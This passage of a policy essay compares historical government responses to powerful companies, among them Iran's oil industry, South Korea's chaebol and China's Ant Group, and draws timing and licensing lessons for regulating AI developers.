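Iran's shah cancelled the original concession in 1932 and got slightly better terms a year later. In 1951 Iran nationalised the industry. It had a legal right to its oil, but the companies refused to buy it, and Iran had no tankers, other customers or allies. Output fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952, while the companies pumped more elsewhere. In 1953 the British and American intelligence services helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and a group of Western companies took over production the next year.

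In 1950 Saudi Arabia bargained for and won half the profits of Aramco, the American company that produced its oil, and the US government let Aramco subtract the payment from its American tax. Aramco paid Saudi Arabia about $110 million in 1951, and the company's US tax bill fell from about $50 million to about $6 million. The US government accepted the lost revenue to keep Saudi Arabia friendly, and Aramco gave up very little.

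The producing countries spent the next two decades acquiring what Iran had lacked. They trained engineers and lawyers, set up national oil companies, and compared contracts with each other. In August 1960 the companies cut the price on which they paid tax, and five producing countries responded by meeting in Baghdad and founding OPEC. The producing countries gained the stronger bargaining position only when buyers ran short of other sources. In 1970 Libya's new military government ordered Occidental, a smaller American company, to cut its output. Occidental depended on Libyan oil to supply Europe, and within months it accepted a higher price and a higher tax. The larger companies soon had to do the same. Iraq nationalised its main producer in 1972, Iran took over its industry in 1973, and Kuwait, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia had completed their takeovers by 1980. Norway, which had a capable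 tax service before it had oil, introduced its special petroleum tax four years after production began.

### South Korea's chaebol

South Korea's government helped a few companies grow very large. Park Chung-hee seized power in 1961, arrested leading businessmen for corruption and released them in return for promises to build factories. He also took control of the banks, and for nearly twenty years his government steered cheap loans to family-run business groups, the chaebol, that met its export targets. According to Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the sales of the ten largest groups rose from the equivalent of 15 percent of national output in 1974 to 67 percent in 1984. Sales overstate the groups' share of output, but the groups had clearly grown much faster than the economy.

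In *Crony Capitalism* (2002), the political scientist David Kang describes South Korea's government and its big business groups as mutual hostages. Officials could ruin a group by cutting off its credit, but the country's growth and the president's political funds depended on the groups. In 1985 the government ruined Kukje, one of the ten largest groups, by having the banks it controlled cut off credit. Kukje's companies went to other groups. Many Koreans believed this happened because its chairman had given too little to the president's favourite causes. The Constitutional Court ruled the break-up unconstitutional in 1993, too late to help Kukje.

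South Korea's government was also losing control of credit. The business groups bought finance companies and borrowed abroad. After 1987, politicians needed money for competitive elections. A 1980 law against monopolies and later limits on shareholdings between companies in a group had modest effects. In 1992 the founder of Hyundai, Chung Ju-yung, ran for president and got about 16 percent of the vote. The winner's officials then restricted Hyundai's access to loans, so the state still had some power.

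The financial crisis of 1997 gave the South Korean government much more power over the country's largest business groups. The 30 largest had debts averaging about five times their owners' capital, several went bankrupt, and the country needed an international rescue of about $58 billion. In January 1998 the heads of the largest groups agreed to reduce their debts, stop guaranteeing each other's loans and publish combined accounts. But Daewoo kept borrowing, and the government let it fail in 1999.

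These rules lasted, but punishing the families was harder. Courts convicted Samsung's chairman, Lee Kun-hee, in 1996 of bribing a president and in 2008 of tax evasion, and he was pardoned both times. The government said it granted the second pardon because it needed his help with a bid for the Winter Olympics. His son, Lee Jae-yong, was also convicted of bribery, and was pardoned in 2022 to help the economy. South Korea is the clearest example of a state that learned to regulate powerful companies but still found them too necessary to punish.

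### China and Ant Group

Ant Group ran Alipay, a payment app that grew out of the shopping company Alibaba, and used it to sell loans, insurance and investments. Its money-market fund, Yu'e Bao, opened in 2013 and held about 1.7 trillion yuan in 2018. Regulators had mostly let technology companies start businesses before getting approval.

*Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) describes how companies in China, which couldn't give money to election campaigns, sought influence in other ways. They let investors with family ties to senior leaders buy shares early, which gave powerful people a reason to dislike strict rules. They hired former regulators and paid for academics' projects and conferences. When the government drafted a law on online shopping, Alibaba and Tencent got reports to the country's top leaders, and the final 2018 version dropped or weakened many of the duties in the first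 draft. Regulators also knew that the leaders wanted the industry to grow. When Alibaba's rival JD.com complained in 2015 that Alibaba was forcing merchants to sell only on its site, little happened for five years.

In autumn 2020 Ant was about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $310 billion, more than that of any of China's four big state banks (McGregor, 2020, *China's markets welcome homegrown tech*). On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, and two days before trading was due to start, the authorities stopped the sale. Ma's speech may only have brought the decision forward. The central bank had long been worried about Ant's lending, and investigators had found well-connected families among its investors.

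Other agencies then competed to show their loyalty. The antitrust regulator opened an investigation into Alibaba on Christmas Eve and fined it almost $2.8 billion four months later. Another agency began investigating the taxi app Didi two days after the company sold shares in New York. The campaign ended in July 2023, when regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million), according to Fortune (2023). By then Ma had given up control of Ant, and the company bought back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, a quarter of its 2020 valuation.

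### How long the responses took

The next table dates each case from the event that gave the company its unusual power. It lists railroads and Standard Oil separately, and uses Iran as the example for the oil companies.

| Case | Power begins to build | First serious limit | Lasting settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 1765, Bengal tax grant | 1773, loan with conditions (8 years) | 1784, India Act (19 years) |
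| US railroads | 1869, first line across the continent | 1887, commission created (18 years) | 1906, commission can set maximum rates (37 years) |
| Standard Oil | 1882, trust formed | 1892, Ohio court order (10 years) | 1911, break-up (29 years) |
| Oil companies in Iran | 1908, oil found | 1933, new concession terms (25 years) | 1973, Iran takes over the industry (65 years) |
| Chaebol | 1961, state-directed credit | 1980, law against monopolies (19 years) | 1998, debt and accounting rules (37 years) |
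| Ant Group | 2013, Yu'e Bao opens | 2020, share sale stopped (7 years) | 2023, final fine (10 years) |

Some of these dates are debatable (counting from Standard's founding in 1870, for example, would add 12 years), but the order of events is the same in every row. The median first limit came after 14 years and the median settlement after 33. Most of the delay came after the state had begun to act, as it discovered that its order didn't reach the company, its commission couldn't set rates or its oil had no buyers. Only China went from the first limit to a settlement within a few years. A new AI law or agency should therefore count as the beginning of a government's response, and the railroad commission's history suggests that the industry may even welcome it.

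In most of these cases, something other than the company's size led the state to act. The trigger was a company's request for a rescue in 1772, a banking crisis in 1997, an insulting speech in 2020, and, for Standard Oil, a combination of journalism and a new president. Officials usually knew about the problem well before. Since such events determine when the state acts, how well it acts depends on what it has already built. Roosevelt's government could support its suit against Standard with 12,000 pages of material because it had created the Bureau of Corporations three years earlier. China had merged three antitrust offices into one in 2018, two years before it used the new regulator on Alibaba. Congress, by contrast, created the railroad commission after a court ruling left a gap, and it took 19 years to learn what the commission lacked.

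### What the quick responses shared, and what they cost

The fastest government actions were Parliament's demand for money from the East India Company in 1767, South Korea's destruction of Kukje, Libya's pressure on Occidental and China's halt of Ant's share sale. In each case, officials used a power they already had over something the company needed. The East India Company needed its charter and the government's goodwill, Kukje needed its next loan, Occidental needed Libyan oil, and Ant needed permission to sell shares. Standard Oil, by contrast, paid for its growth out of profits and needed no federal licence, loan or contract, so the government had to win a lawsuit, which took almost five years from filing.

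By this reasoning, governments have the most influence over AI developers while developers still need investors, chips and electricity, and that influence will decline if developers can fund themselves from profits. Regulators could have delayed Anthropic's share sale, but the company now has the money, so that opportunity has gone. However, Anthropic may need to raise more from investors to meet its enormous commitments to suppliers.

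A small group also made each of these decisions without waiting for a court, which had a drawback. In China, it created uncertainty. Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, compared 41 industries in which the large platforms had been active with 127 in which they hadn't, before and after new antitrust guidelines took effect in February 2021. Relative to the others, the affected industries saw investments fall by 22.66 percent and the number of new companies fall by 17.37 percent, although the hope had been that restraining the large platforms would make room for newcomers.

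The guidelines came in the middle of a much wider campaign, so the study can't separate the antitrust rules' effect on the fall from the effects of the Didi investigation or general fear of what might come next. That hardly matters here, because the whole campaign is an example of a quick response. The study ends in 2022, so it doesn't show whether investment later recovered. Shareholders lost more than $1 trillion in market value during the campaign.

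Regulators gained the most from the campaign. Zhang found that it brought them prestige and authority, and some claimed powers beyond their own laws. For instance, the central bank announced that it might break up payment companies, which the antitrust law didn't allow. The campaign was also less of a defeat for lobbying than it looked. The antitrust regulator's draft guidelines of November 2020 would have made it easier to prove that a platform was dominant, but the final version three months later left those provisions out.

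Britain reached its 1767 bargain with the East India Company quickly because it asked only for money, but the yearly payments then made the government a kind of partner in Bengal. Parliament let the company raise its dividend again in 1769 so long as the payments continued. A government that owned a large stake in AI developers, or relied on them for tax, could easily make the same mistake.

The slower responses also had serious drawbacks. Standard Oil's rivals waited 29 years for the break-up, and the act of 1773 came too late for the Bengalis who died in the famine of 1770. But a court had heard Standard's side, other companies could read the ruling and learn what was forbidden, and no president could use the same power against a critic the next week. The American orders against Anthropic in 2026 were closer to the Chinese response, although a judge was able to review one of them within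 weeks.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Historians write about companies that became famous for their power, usually because a state eventually confronted them. Suppose 100 companies each came to dominate an industry, and 80 lost their position to rivals, 10 ended in a dramatic fight with a government, and 10 kept their influence unnoticed. A reader of the famous cases would see only the ten fights and might conclude that states always win in the end. The famous cases can't show how often a company's power fades without government action or how often it lasts.

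The US Justice Department sued the computer maker IBM for monopoly in 1969 and dropped the case as without merit in 1982, by which time smaller computers were starting to weaken IBM. Standard Oil was also losing ground to rivals before its break-up. These examples support Goldstein and Salib's view that competition can do much to limit companies' power. Examples of quiet influence are hard to find because it is hidden, but the railroads came close between 1887 and 1906, when a commission existed but did very little. The table is also biased in where its stories end, because it was built so that each row finishes with a settlement. Samsung's pardons suggest that South Korea's story hasn't really ended.

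The East India Company is the hardest to compare with an AI developer, since it governed territory and by the early 1800s had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. Those soldiers were in India, so they explain why the rulers of Bengal lost but not why the company survived for so long in London, where it used connections, loans and well-placed shareholders like any other company. Its dealings in London are therefore still a useful comparison. Its record in India also shows that a company can be answerable to its home government and out of control in a weaker country, which might matter to countries that only buy access to American models.

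AI developers' faster growth is the more serious difference. American AI revenue was about $41 billion in 2025 and by some measures had passed $100 billion by September 2026, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Amodei has said that power in the industry concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". An older company growing 6 percent a year would have become about 5.4 times as large in the 29 years between Standard's trust and its break-up. A developer growing 65 percent a year would grow that much in less than three and a half years, and one growing twelvefold a year, as Anthropic recently did, would do so in about eight months. Even for Ant, the fastest-growing company of the five cases, the first serious limit took seven years to arrive.

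However, company size may be a poor guide to how long governments have to act. Turning money into influence also takes time, because elections come every two years, officials change jobs slowly, and relationships with senators develop gradually. The AI super PACs had plenty of money in 2026 and, like the crypto industry that year, lost many of the races they cared about. Legislatures take about as long to pass a law as they did in 1906. But nobody had to worry that Standard Oil would release something in 1895 that would still be dangerous in 1911, and the time between a company's first large profits and the point when it could do something a later law can't undo has certainly become shorter.

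These response times don't carry over to AI, and a government that waited 33 years for a settlement with AI developers would probably be too late. The finding about preparation still applies, and faster growth makes it more important. It depends only on crises arriving without warning and agencies taking years to learn their job, and both are still true.

A company's needs probably still matter too, but this is less certain because the pattern was picked out after the fact from a handful of cases. The same goes for the role of rivals. Northern manufacturers helped to end the Indian monopoly, independent refiners complained about Standard for decades, and Libya won by starting with a company that had competitors. Stigler expected the firms with the most at stake to organise best, and in several of these cases some of the best-organised opponents were other businesses. AI has such businesses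 too, including software companies, publishers and developers that trail the leader. They want protection for themselves, as the northern manufacturers did, so their help warrants some suspicion.

Britain's practice of giving the East India Company a fixed-term charter would be easy to copy. From 1793 each charter lasted twenty years, so the company had to defend its privileges before Parliament in 1813, 1833 and 1853, whether or not there was a crisis. It lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. A frontier AI developer's licence could expire in the same way, after two or three years because these companies grow so fast. The developer would lobby hard before each renewal, as drug companies do over their review deadlines, but its opponents would also know the date and could prepare.
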